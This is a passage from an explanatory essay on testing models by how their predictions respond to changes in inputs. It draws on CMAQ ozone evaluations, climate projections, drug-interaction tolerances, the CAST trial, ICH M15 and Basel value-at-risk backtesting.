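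They also varied the chemical mechanism, the simplified set of reactions the model uses to calculate ozone. They ran all three summers with two mechanisms, CB4 and SAPRC, and later added runs for 2002 and 2005 with a newer one, CB05, and updated emission estimates. The table gives the average fall in ozone on each site's worst days, those at or above its 95th percentile. The averages leave out sites where ozone rose.

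| Period | Measured fall | CB4 | SAPRC | CB05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2004 | 19.6 ppb | 10.7 ppb (55%) | 13.8 ppb (70%) | – |
| 2002 to 2005 | 12.9 ppb | 6.3 ppb (49%) | 7.1 ppb (55%) | 8.5 ppb (66%) |

Every version of the model underestimated the fall in ozone. On median days, the modelled falls were between 47% and 63% of the measured ones. Percentage changes matter more than ppb for the relative response factor, and the CB05 version did slightly better on that measure. Ozone on the worst days fell by 13.4% between 2002 and 2005, compared with 9.8% in CB05. From a measured starting value of 80 ppb, CB05's percentage would give a forecast of 72 ppb, while the measured percentage would give 69 ppb.

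An operational evaluation could easily miss a failure of this size. Median ozone fell by 11.9% between 2002 and 2005. A model that was exactly right in 2002 and predicted no change would be about 13.5% too high in 2005, which is still within Emery's 15% criterion for bias.

With CB4, CMAQ underestimated ozone when the measured level exceeded about 90 ppb, which happened at many sites in 2002 and few afterwards. Modelled ozone therefore started from too low a peak in 2002 and had less room to fall. With SAPRC, CMAQ matched the worst days much better, to within 10 ppb at most sites in all three summers, but still missed almost half of the fall to 2005.

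Emissions of nitrogen oxides hardly changed between the summers of 2004 and 2005, so comparing the two provided a separate test of the models' response to weather. Ozone rose by more than 15 ppb in places as the weather turned hot. SAPRC reproduced this rise, while CB4 predicted half of it or less at many sites. A good deal of SAPRC's advantage for 2002 to 2004 therefore came from how it handled the cool summer of 2004, which makes its better score weaker evidence that it handles emissions well.

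Gilliland and colleagues also found signs that CMAQ transports too little pollution over long distances. Day-to-day changes in ozone were correlated over longer distances in the measurements than in the model. Aircraft downwind of the Ohio River Valley, where many of the power plants are, measured more ozone and nitrogen oxides above two kilometres than CMAQ simulated. If pollution from distant chimneys contributes too little to a city's modelled ozone, the model will also underestimate how much cutting that pollution would reduce the city's ozone.

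### Separating emissions from weather

Foley, Hogrefe and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic evaluation of CMAQ part I*, repeated the test with a newer version of CMAQ and separated the two causes by swapping the inputs. Besides ordinary runs for 2002 and 2005, they ran the model with 2005 emissions and 2002 weather, and with 2002 emissions and 2005 weather. Then

effect of emissions = ozone (2005 emissions, 2002 weather) − ozone (2002 emissions, 2002 weather)

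effect of weather = ozone (2002 emissions, 2005 weather) − ozone (2002 emissions, 2002 weather)

These two effects need not add up to the total change, because the effect of an emissions cut can depend on the weather. Here the remainder was small, within about 2 ppb.

Swapping the inputs is complicated because emissions depend on the weather. On hot days people use more air conditioning and power plants burn more fuel, so combining the hourly emissions of 2002 with the weather of 2005 could pair a hot day with a cool day's emissions. To avoid this, the team took each plant's hourly pattern from the year that supplied the weather and scaled it to match the plant's total summer emissions in the other year.

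On high-ozone days, the emission cuts lowered modelled ozone by about twice as much as the change in weather did. The team had picked 2002 and 2005 because the two years had similar numbers of days that favour ozone. Even so, the change in weather alone raised or lowered modelled ozone by up to 15 ppb, depending on the place.

The two criteria also gave different results for the newer version. Its typical bias on high-ozone days was smaller in both years than the previous version's, but it still underestimated the fall in ozone between them. The predicted fall moved somewhat closer to the measurements at rural sites and further from them at urban and suburban ones. Foley and colleagues suggest this may be because the new version used estimates of vehicle emissions that were a third higher. Those estimates may have made organic compounds the scarcer ingredient in more cities, so that cutting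 nitrogen oxides reduced ozone less there.

A swapped run that combines 2002 weather with 2005 emissions can't be checked against observations, because that combination never occurred. The nearest substitute is a statistical estimate of how much the weather changed measured ozone, based on records of temperature, wind, humidity and similar variables. Foley and colleagues found that this estimate broadly agreed with the weather effect in CMAQ, which suggests that the part of the ozone decline CMAQ missed is due to emissions. This evidence is useful but indirect, since the estimate comes from another model. Gilliland and colleagues estimated that such adjustments capture 70% to 80% of the weather's year-to-year influence, and decided against using them.

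"Lies with emissions" could mean either that CMAQ responds too weakly to a cut or that the real cut was larger than the one in its inputs. The chimney monitors rule out a large input error for power plants, but not for cars, lorries and building machinery. Modelled early-morning nitrogen dioxide, which depends heavily on local emissions, was above the measurements at 45 urban sites in 2002 and further above them in 2005. This suggests that ground-level emissions fell faster than officially estimated. Other researchers had already adjusted those estimates, which brought the modelled fall closer to the measured one but did not close the gap.

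### Does the ratio work?

The run with 2005 emissions and 2002 weather is the kind a state makes when planning for a future year. Foley and colleagues used it in their second paper to test the relative response factor. They treated 2005 as the future year and compared the forecasts with measured design values at 619 sites.

| Result at 619 sites | Future model output used directly | Ratio method |
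|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 4.1 ppb too high | 3.8 ppb too high |
| Root mean square error | 8.5 ppb | 6.6 ppb |
| Variation between sites explained (R²) | 37% | 67% |
| Correct about the 84 ppb standard | 77% | 82% |
| Correct about the 75 ppb standard | 72% | 79% |

The ratio greatly improved the forecasts of which sites would have more ozone than others, because it removed much of the model's error in level at each site. It barely reduced the average bias, which comes largely from error in the response. Some of that bias came from the weather, and it fell to 2.4 ppb when the team used 2005 weather in the future run as well. The rest remained because CMAQ's errors on high-ozone days differed between the two years and so could not cancel.

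Foley and colleagues also checked how accurate the method would be with a perfect model, by calculating the ratio from measured ozone in both years. The method still explained only 68% of the variation between sites, with a root mean square error of 5.6 ppb. Much of the remaining scatter therefore comes from using two summers to predict a figure that covers three years.

When a model underestimates the response to emission cuts, the air ends up cleaner than forecast, which is a fairly safe error for public health. But planners are tempted to correct for it. According to Foley and colleagues, Pegues and others (2011) identified three states that cited dynamic evaluations as grounds for strengthening the modelled response in their plans to meet the standard by 2009. The stronger response let the states justify weaker controls, and their predictions of compliance turned out wrong. Planners can't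 assume that a shortfall found for one set of cuts and one pair of summers will be the same in another episode.

Later work with longer records, described in EPA's *CMAQ Dynamic Evaluation and Trend Analysis*, confirmed that conclusions about the model's responsiveness depend on which two years researchers compare. The model's errors vary from summer to summer, so a comparison of two summers includes the difference between their errors in the response. For this reason, Toro, Foley and colleagues (2021) used every year from 2002 to 2016 in *Evaluation of 15 years of modeled atmospheric oxidized nitrogen compounds*. EPA researchers also ran a version of CMAQ for 1990 to 2010 and compared its trends with measurements at 365 sites. High and median summer ozone fell at most sites in both the model and the measurements.

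A long record averages out the effects of weather, but over twenty years emissions fall gradually while many other things change, so their effect is harder to isolate than it was with the abrupt change of 2003 and 2004. EPA also compares how strongly each new version of CMAQ and the previous version respond to a cut in emissions. This comparison can reveal an unexpected change in the model, but it can't show which version is right.

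### Climate models that agree about the past

Climate modellers face the same confusion between inputs and response, and they have only one planet to observe. The main input to a climate model is forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the earth takes in and the energy it gives off, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases increase forcing. Aerosols, tiny particles such as sulphate from burning coal, mostly reduce it by reflecting sunlight. The response is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide.

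A simple energy balance links them:

warming = S × (forcing − heat going into the oceans)

where S is the sensitivity in degrees per watt per square metre. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, puts the observed warming at 0.7°C and the heat going into the oceans at about 0.7 watts. A model with a forcing of 1.4 watts matches that warming if S is 1.0. A model with weaker aerosol cooling, and so a forcing of 2.1 watts, matches it if S is 0.5. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so the first model implies 3.7°C of eventual warming and the second about 1.9°C. Both fit the past exactly.

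Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this pattern in real models. The total forcing from human activity over the twentieth century differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, and models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Much of the difference came from the modellers' assumptions about aerosols, which spanned a threefold range. Knutti found the same tendency in a newer set of models, with a moderate correlation of about −0.5.

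This can happen without deliberate tuning. Modellers know how much the world has warmed, and Knutti thinks it plausible that this knowledge influenced which forcing data they chose and which uncertain processes they included. Schwartz and others had argued in 2007 that the close agreement between models and observations gives a false sense of certainty. Knutti replied that it is natural to use the observed warming to narrow down models, as long as everyone treats it as a constraint and not as independent verification. He is defending the practice, but he also concedes that the match is a result of calibration.

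Only 7 of the 23 models included the effect by which aerosols make clouds brighter. As an illustration, Knutti supposed that the missing effects added a further 0.5 watts of cooling. The average sensitivity would then have to rise from 3.2°C to about 5.2°C for the models to keep matching the past, and long-term warming would be much larger. He thought it more likely that the total aerosol effect is small. He also found that the link between forcing and sensitivity made little difference to the range of projections for 2100, by which time greenhouse gases outweigh aerosols. Scientists attribute warming to human activity mainly from its pattern across the globe and over time, and a model can match the global average without reproducing that pattern.

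### Scoring old forecasts on the forcing that occurred

Nobody could have tuned a projection to match warming that happened after it was published. But its author had to guess future emissions as well as model the climate, and the outcome tests both together. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) took 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, and scored each one twice against the temperatures that followed.

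For the first score, they compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. For the second, they compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

The factor of 3.7 watts converts the result into degrees of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming with 1.5 watts of added forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.4°C with 1.0 watt. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the implied response is 3.7 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 1.48°C for the projection and 3.7 × 0.4 / 1.0 = 1.48°C for the world, so the error came from the modeller's assumptions about emissions. Hausfather and colleagues fitted a line through all the years instead of using only the end points, and counted a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations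 included zero.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, and 14 were consistent on warming per unit of forcing. Five projections failed the first test but passed the second, including two of the three scenarios that James Hansen's team published in 1988, while Mitchell's 1970 projection did the reverse. Several models of the 1970s were too sensitive because they left out the slow uptake of heat by the oceans, and their forcing was too low because carbon dioxide was the only human influence they included. These errors offset each other in the temperature comparison, but scoring by forcing exposed them. One of the study's co-authors, writing on the blog RealClimate (2019), rated a 1972 projection by Sawyer the most accurate on both temperature and forcing, but attributed this partly to luck.

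The rise from 10 to 14 supports the models' physics, but the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Five of the 17 projections come from two papers by Hansen's team, so they aren't independent. A projection also passes whenever the data can't rule it out, which is more likely when the data are uncertain. No one measures past forcing directly, so Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 estimates of it. They left a 2007 projection out of the main results because ten years of data were too few to test it well.

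### What a correction can excuse

A correction is fair when it removes errors in something the modeller did not claim to predict. McKitrick (2020), a critic of the study, explained that economic projections from outside the climate model supply the emissions, and a submodel then converts emissions into concentrations of gases in the air, and concentrations into forcing. Hausfather and colleagues justify their correction by arguing that climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee human behaviour, which is reasonable for emissions. But replacing the projected forcing with the estimated one also removes from the score any scientific errors in the submodel, such as leaving too much carbon dioxide in the air.

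Dividing the output by the input also assumes that the two are proportional. In Hansen's third scenario, forcing was almost constant after 2000, but modelled temperature could keep rising because the oceans were still warming in response to earlier forcing. The implied response was therefore too high, and the scenario failed, although the same model produced the two scenarios that passed.

The invented AI models from earlier, A and B, show both the value of a correction and this weakness. Suppose two forecasters, one using each model, assume that computing power will grow fourfold a year, and both forecast a rise of 24 points over two years. Computing power instead grows twofold a year and the score rises by 18 points, so both forecasts are 6 points too high. Rerunning the models with the actual growth gives 12 points for Model A and 18 for Model B, which shows that Model B is better, as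 the original forecasts could not. Dividing the points by the number of doublings in computing power would wrongly suggest that Model B had failed. Its forecast was 24 points for four doublings, or 6 each, while the outcome was 18 points for two doublings, or 9 each. These rates differ because half of Model B's forecast rise came from the passage of time.

Rerunning the original model is therefore safer than dividing, provided the forecaster specifies beforehand which inputs may be corrected and changes nothing else. Otherwise, a forecaster whose forecast was wrong can search for an input that explains the error and leave uncorrected any input whose correction would worsen the score.

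Even a fair correction doesn't help someone who acted on the original forecast. Hansen's middle scenario, which his team had called perhaps the most plausible of the three, projected more warming by 2017 than occurred, so anyone who relied on it planned for too much. Hausfather and colleagues published both scores. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, did likewise in its chart *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, which plots the old projections once against time and once against forcing.

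## Medicine: the twofold rule for drug interactions and the test of surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers can often observe a response directly, by giving a drug to some people and not to others, whereas climate modellers have to infer responses from records in which many things changed at once. Even so, drug modellers have accepted predictions with errors large enough to hide an entire interaction between two drugs, and doctors have prescribed drugs that improved a measurement but raised the death rate.

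### How one drug changes the level of another

Enzymes in the liver and gut break down many drugs. A drug that blocks one of these enzymes (an inhibitor) can make another drug build up in the blood and become toxic. A drug that makes the body produce more of the enzyme (an inducer) can lower the other drug's level until it no longer works. Developers can't test every combination in people, so they use physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) models. A PBPK model represents the body as organs connected by blood flow and calculates how a drug's concentration changes as the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes it.

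To measure an interaction, researchers compare exposure, which is the area under the curve of blood concentration against time:

interaction ratio = exposure with the second drug / exposure without it

A ratio of 1 means that the drugs don't interact, and a ratio of 3 means that the second drug triples exposure to the first. Under the twofold rule, a prediction succeeds if it lies between half and twice the observed ratio. *Application of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling to Evaluate the Drug–Drug and Drug–Disease Interactions of Apatinib* (2021) calls this the current consensus.

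The interaction ratio measures how drug exposure responds when one input changes, so the twofold rule sets a tolerance for a response. British transport modellers also set such a tolerance, but their accepted range for the fuel elasticity excludes zero, so a model in which drivers ignore fuel prices fails. The twofold rule can pass a model that misses a weak interaction. If the observed ratio is 1.5, the rule accepts any prediction from 0.75 to 3.0, which includes no interaction (1.0) and a 25% fall in exposure (0.75) when the real change is a 50% rise.

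Guest and colleagues (2011), in *Critique of the Two-fold Measure of Prediction Success for Ratios*, objected that the rule makes success too easy when the observed ratio is below 2. This also distorts comparisons between prediction methods if the test database contains many weak interactions. For example, if 60 of the 100 interactions in a database have ratios between 1 and 2, predicting "no interaction" every time will score at least 60% without a model.

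Guest and colleagues proposed a limit that depends on the observed ratio, R:

limit = (1 + 2(R − 1)) / R

A prediction succeeds if it lies between R / limit and R × limit. For an observed ratio R of 1.5, the limit is 2/1.5, or 1.33, and the accepted band runs from 1.125 to 2.0. The top of the band is always 1 + 2(R − 1), so a model may predict up to twice the observed increase. The twofold rule allows up to twice the whole ratio, including the 1 that would be there without any interaction. For very strong interactions, the limit approaches 2 and the two rules nearly agree.

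When R is 1, this limit is also 1, so only a perfect prediction would succeed. That is unreasonable because two clinical studies of the same pair of drugs rarely give identical ratios. Guest and colleagues therefore also considered variability, which modellers include by replacing the first 1 in the formula with a number δ, often 1.25.

| Observed ratio | Twofold rule accepts | Guest's limits accept | Guest's limits with δ = 1.25 accept |
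|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 to 2.0 | 1.0 only | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 to 3.0 | 1.125 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 1.33 to 3.0 | 1.23 to 3.25 |
| 5.0 | 2.5 to 10 | 2.8 to 9.0 | 2.7 to 9.25 |
| 10 | 5.0 to 20 | 5.3 to 19 | 5.2 to 19.25 |

The allowance for variability brings back part of the original problem. With δ at 1.25, a prediction of no interaction succeeds for every observed ratio from 1 to 1.5. This is hard to avoid, because a stricter rule would reward models for matching noise. If repeated studies can differ by 25%, one study with a ratio of 1.2 is weak evidence that the drugs interact.

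Guest and colleagues compared the two rules on interactions with midazolam, a sedative often used to measure the activity of CYP3A, a group of enzymes that breaks down many drugs. They used Simcyp, a commercial PBPK program, to make the predictions. Measured accuracy was 21% lower under the new limits, mostly because of weak interactions. Including variability doubled the success rate for weak interactions. Earlier studies had reported that models predicted strong interactions less accurately than weak ones. This pattern disappeared under the new limits, so the leniency of the old rule probably explains much of it.

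The twofold rule may also be too strict in some cases, because a model shouldn't have to match an experiment more closely than a repeat of the experiment would. *Deciding on Success Criteria for Predictability of Pharmacokinetic Parameters* considers how well one clinical study would predict the results of another, and concludes that it is sometimes unreasonable to expect agreement within a factor of two when the observed data come from small studies. It proposes tying the limit to the variation in the observed value.

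Modellers now often report both measures. In *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite*, published in 2026, 27 of 30 predicted exposure ratios were within a factor of two of the observed ratios, and 25 were within Guest's limits. Others still apply the twofold rule to exposure itself, as in *PBPK modeling of the antidepressant doxepin incorporating CYP2D6 genotype for precision pharmacotherapy*. Guest's objection doesn't apply there, because exposure to a single drug has no value that means "no effect".

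### What a pass was worth for one drug

Watanabe, Ishizuka and colleagues (2021), in *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic modelling to predict the clinical effect of CYP3A inhibitors/inducers*, used Guest's limits to check a model of esaxerenone, a blood-pressure drug. A study with a radioactive tracer had suggested that CYP3A was responsible for about 30% of the drug's removal from the body. If an inhibitor blocks an enzyme completely, only the other routes remain, so roughly

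interaction ratio = 1 / (1 − share removed by the enzyme)

With the rough formula, a share of 0.30 gives a ratio of 1.43. In a clinical study with itraconazole, a strong CYP3A inhibitor, the observed ratio was 1.53. Watanabe and colleagues raised the share to 0.35, which gives 1.54 with the rough formula and gave 1.55 with their full model. The model easily passed, since the accepted band was 1.01 to 2.31, but they had adjusted it to match this result.

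Rifampicin, a strong inducer, provided a more independent test. The model predicted that rifampicin would cut exposure to 0.34 of the normal level, and the observed figure was 0.31. Modelled exposure was 17% too high without rifampicin and 26% too high with it, so most of the error cancelled in the ratio. Errors in present ozone cancel in much the same way in EPA's relative response factor.

The limits are too wide to show much about small effects. In people with mild liver disease, observed exposure to esaxerenone was 18% lower than in people with normal livers, while the model predicted that it would be 7% higher. The prediction was in the wrong direction but still within the limits. The clinical study had found no real difference between the groups, so the observed reduction may have been due to chance, and the model may not be wrong. But passing this test is little evidence that the model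 represents liver disease correctly.

Watanabe and colleagues then predicted interactions with five inhibitors that nobody had tested with esaxerenone. The predicted ratios ranged from 1.30 to 1.47. Even if clinical studies later found exactly these values, a model that predicted no interaction would also pass, because all five are below 1.5.

### Drugs that suppressed heartbeats and raised mortality

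Clinical trials can take years when the outcome is death or a stroke. Researchers often save time with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, for example, and tumour size for survival.

In the 1980s, extra heartbeats seemed to cardiologists a sensible surrogate for the risk of sudden death after a heart attack. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them reduced deaths from abnormal heart rhythms (Pratt and Moye, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*).

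The trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a plan to enrol 4,400 patients. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to find out whether any suppressed the extra beats. About three-quarters responded. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who received which. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 1,727 randomised patients, of whom 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo.

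The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. The final analysis, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), covered 1,498 patients. Journal Watch (1991) gives the death counts after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
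| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is roughly one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Pratt and Moye report that in the interim results, deaths from abnormal rhythms were 3.6 times as common on the two drugs as on placebo. The investigators kept testing moricizine but stopped that part of the trial early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

The investigators admitted only patients in whom the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, so by the surrogate's standard the treatment had succeeded in every patient before the main trial began. A failure to suppress the beats therefore couldn't explain the result. The placebo patients had met the same requirement, so the selection didn't bias the comparison.

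The extra beats were and remained a good predictor of death in untreated patients. A likely reason is that damage to the heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths. A drug that suppresses the beats doesn't repair the muscle, and it may do harm that the count of extra beats doesn't reflect.

### How to test a surrogate

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for surrogates. The surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once a researcher knows a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction.

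A surrogate can predict the outcome and still fail this criterion. Suppose a drug in a trial suppresses extra heartbeats in most patients but also raises everyone's risk of death by 4 percentage points.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with few extra beats | 20% | 80% |
| Deaths among patients with few extra beats | 5% | 9% |
| Deaths among patients with many extra beats | 10% | 14% |
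| Deaths among all patients | 9% | 10% |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats die less often. The drug nevertheless raises deaths from 9% to 10%. A researcher who had only the placebo figures would expect it to cut them to 6%, because it moves most patients into the safer category. The number of extra beats fails Prentice's criterion for a surrogate because patients with the same number die more often if they took the drug.

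The criterion is hard to apply. It requires the treatment to have no remaining effect once the surrogate is known, and a trial that is too small can miss such an effect. The comparison within each row of the table is also not randomized. Patients with few extra beats on placebo have few without treatment, while many of those with few on the drug would have had many without it, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Most importantly, the trial covers only one treatment, and a surrogate that captures all the effects of one drug may miss the side effects of another.

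Statisticians later developed a test that compares whole trials. They collect randomised trials of different treatments, and for each trial they record the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate

For a good surrogate, the trials lie close to the line and a is close to zero, so a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged also leaves the outcome unchanged. Researchers can then use the effect on the surrogate in a new trial to predict the effect on the outcome. The invented drug would lie far from any such line because it greatly improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

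This is the response criterion, applied to a measurement instead of a model. It tests whether the outcome changes when an intervention changes the surrogate. EPA's scientists ran a similar test for ozone with one large cut in emissions, whereas the statisticians have an intervention from every trial. But if the treatments in those trials all work in much the same way, the line may not hold for a drug that works differently. The method also needs many trials that measured the real outcome, which are the slow and expensive trials that researchers wanted to avoid.

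The same question arises when people use a benchmark score as a stand-in for an AI system's real-world capability. Systems with higher scores may well do more useful work, but training a system on problems much like those in the test could raise its score a lot while improving its practical work only a little. Comparing existing systems therefore can't show whether a change that raises the score also improves the work. Better evidence would come from varying how developers train their systems and measuring how each change affects both the score and the practical work. The score also depends on the conditions of the test.

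### Setting the standard by the use

Guest's limits improve on the twofold rule, but they still don't account for how much harm a wrong prediction would do. Suppose a model predicts that a second drug will raise exposure to the first 1.4-fold. If patients can safely tolerate five times the usual exposure, the true ratio could be 3.5 times the prediction without causing harm. If exposure becomes dangerous at twice the usual level, an underestimate by a factor of 1.5 is dangerous. Using the same tolerance in both cases would be needlessly strict in the first and unsafe in the second.

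The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks for some of the information needed for this calculation. Its *Guideline on the reporting of physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) modelling and simulation* (2018) advises companies to define, if possible, what change in exposure would justify a different dose. It also bases the depth of the evaluation on how much the decision will rely on the simulation.

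The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had set out a general version of this approach in V&V 40, a 2018 standard for computational models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on such models in 2023, which also ties the evidence to the use. Drug regulators now have a common version in the M15 guideline, adopted on 29 January 2026 by ICH, an international body that harmonises their technical requirements. ICH credits V&V 40 for some of the guideline's concepts. EMA's committee for human medicines had approved the text six days before ICH adopted it, according to EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and the FDA has issued it as final guidance.

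ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) contains no universal threshold for accuracy. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, which is the role of the model in answering it, together with any other evidence. It then rates two things as low, medium or high, and justifies each rating:

- model influence, the weight of the model's results in the decision compared with other evidence
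- the consequence of a wrong decision, which combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is

Together, these two ratings determine the model risk, which sets how much evidence the model needs. The risk is low if both ratings are low and high if both are high. When they differ, the company has to explain which one matters more.

The requirements for the same PBPK model can therefore differ greatly depending on its use. A company might use it to choose doses for a small study in which doctors will measure blood levels and watch for side effects. The model's influence is limited, and the doctors can correct a mistake quickly. If the company later used the model instead of a clinical study to tell doctors that two drugs are safe together, the model would be the only evidence. Its influence would be high, and the risk would depend largely on how dangerous extra exposure is.

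The company also specifies technical criteria, the standards that the model and its results must meet for this question. ICH wants companies to set these in advance, explain them and show that they suit the model risk. It encourages validation with independent data, which it says can be essential for some uses. The company can still use a tolerance, but it has to justify the number.

Older rules can also remain in use as a minimum standard. ICH expects every model to meet the accepted standards for its type, whatever the risk. If modellers in a field accept the twofold rule as the standard, a company could cite it, and the regulator would then have to argue that it is too weak for the question.

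ICH and EMA both ask for sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes uncertain inputs and records how much the result changes. EMA suggests testing extreme values, such as a tenfold change for the enzymes that break down drugs. This shows which inputs the conclusion depends on, but not whether the body responds as the model does. Testing that still requires giving the drugs to people, as in the itraconazole and rifampicin studies.

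The FDA has proposed a similar system for AI models that supply evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) was still a draft in July 2026. *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What to Provide*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a seven-step process for assessing whether a model's output is credible for a particular context of use, based on model risk.

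### The objection that this leaves too much to judgement

Without a fixed threshold, two reviewers can reach different decisions about the same model. A company also has an interest in rating its own model as low risk, because it then needs less evidence. Speakers at a workshop in October 2025 said that case-by-case evaluation suits its purpose but takes a lot of resources and varies in consistency (EMA, 2026). Certara, which sells Simcyp, complains that regulators rejected many companies' predictions of drug interactions because nobody had formally qualified the software, and says that it sought qualification to "remove the subjectivity" from reviews. Certara has a commercial interest in that argument, but companies do need to know what evidence will be enough before they pay for it.

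The reply is that a fixed threshold such as the factor of two also rests on judgement, and ignores the particular drug. Under M15, the company has to give its reasons in writing, ideally before it sees the results, and a regulator can challenge them. This makes it harder to choose a tolerance just because the model meets it. But M15 encourages advance agreement with regulators without requiring it, so the protection depends on how firmly regulators insist on such agreement.

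Past practice gives some reason for doubt. A research group working with EMA reviewed the agency's assessments and advice on mechanistic models, which represent the processes that produce a result. The treatment of uncertainty was brief in 65% of the procedures, and the group considered the methods adequate in 46% of those. The procedures came before M15 took effect, so they show how much regulators need to improve but don't show how the new system performs.

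Some participants at the workshop wanted formal qualification to require modellers to check for identification problems, like the one with Models A and B, before fitting anything. Others replied that this would stifle innovation, especially in complex models of disease. The emerging compromise was that modellers should disclose which parameters the data can't determine and how this affects the predictions. A reviewer can then ask whether those parameters matter for the decision.

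Regulators can reduce the inconsistency by qualifying a software platform once for a defined set of uses. EMA did this for Simcyp's predictions of certain enzyme-based interactions, its first such decision. Its experts found the usual performance measures insufficient, partly because the quantity and quality of the data varied between drugs, and partly because the acceptable uncertainty depends on the use. They worked with Certara and used a statistical model to estimate the average error and the scatter of Simcyp's predictions across all the studies. The errors differed substantially between inhibitors that compete with a drug for the enzyme and those that disable the enzyme, a difference that an overall success rate would have hidden.

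This gives reviewers an estimate of uncertainty that they can apply to a particular decision, but the process took two and a half years and applies to version 19 of the software. Anyone who relies on a later version has to show that its predictions are still as good.

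## Bank risk models: counting breaches of a loss forecast

Drug regulators now let companies propose and justify their own standards of accuracy, but bank supervisors have used fixed numerical limits since the 1990s. The limits apply to the accuracy of value at risk, a forecast of how much a bank could lose on its trading. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $50 million on only 1% of days.

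A single day's loss cannot show whether this forecast is right. A loss of $10 million is consistent with it, and so is a loss of $60 million if losses that large are rare enough. Supervisors therefore count breaches, the days on which the loss exceeds the forecast. This test sets a tolerance for how often breaches occur, not for how far a loss may be from the forecast.

Many banks calculate value at risk by historical simulation. The bank works out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 750 trading days. Since 1% of 750 is 7.5, it uses roughly the eighth-worst loss as its forecast for tomorrow.

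### Green, yellow and red

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, introduced the test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank compares its result with the forecast it made the evening before. Each quarter it counts the breaches over the last 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

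The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The 1996 rules multiply value at risk by at least three, and the multiplier rises with the number of breaches.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | none |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 25% |
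| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 33% |

The newer rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, use multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00, which give almost the same percentage increases.

The increases are meant to correct the forecast. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4.

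If breaches are independent of one another and each day has a probability p of a breach, the probability of exactly k breaches in 250 days is

250! / (k! (250 − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

A correct model has p = 0.01, so it should average 2.5 breaches a year. The next table follows from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*.

| Days the forecast really covers | Average breaches a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
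|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice as many breaches as the bank claims therefore has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter limit would catch more of these models but would also penalise more correct ones. With a limit of two breaches, nearly half of all correct models would fail.

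The Basel Committee created the yellow zone because of this weakness. A bank in the yellow zone normally has to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound, for example by counting breaches separately for each part of its trading. The Committee considers a clear but imperfect rule better than judgement alone.

More data would make the test much stronger. Over 1,000 days, a test that allowed up to 14 breaches would pass a correct model about 92% of the time and the 98% model only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and a bank's model and business may change considerably in that time. The Committee also wanted to run the test regularly.

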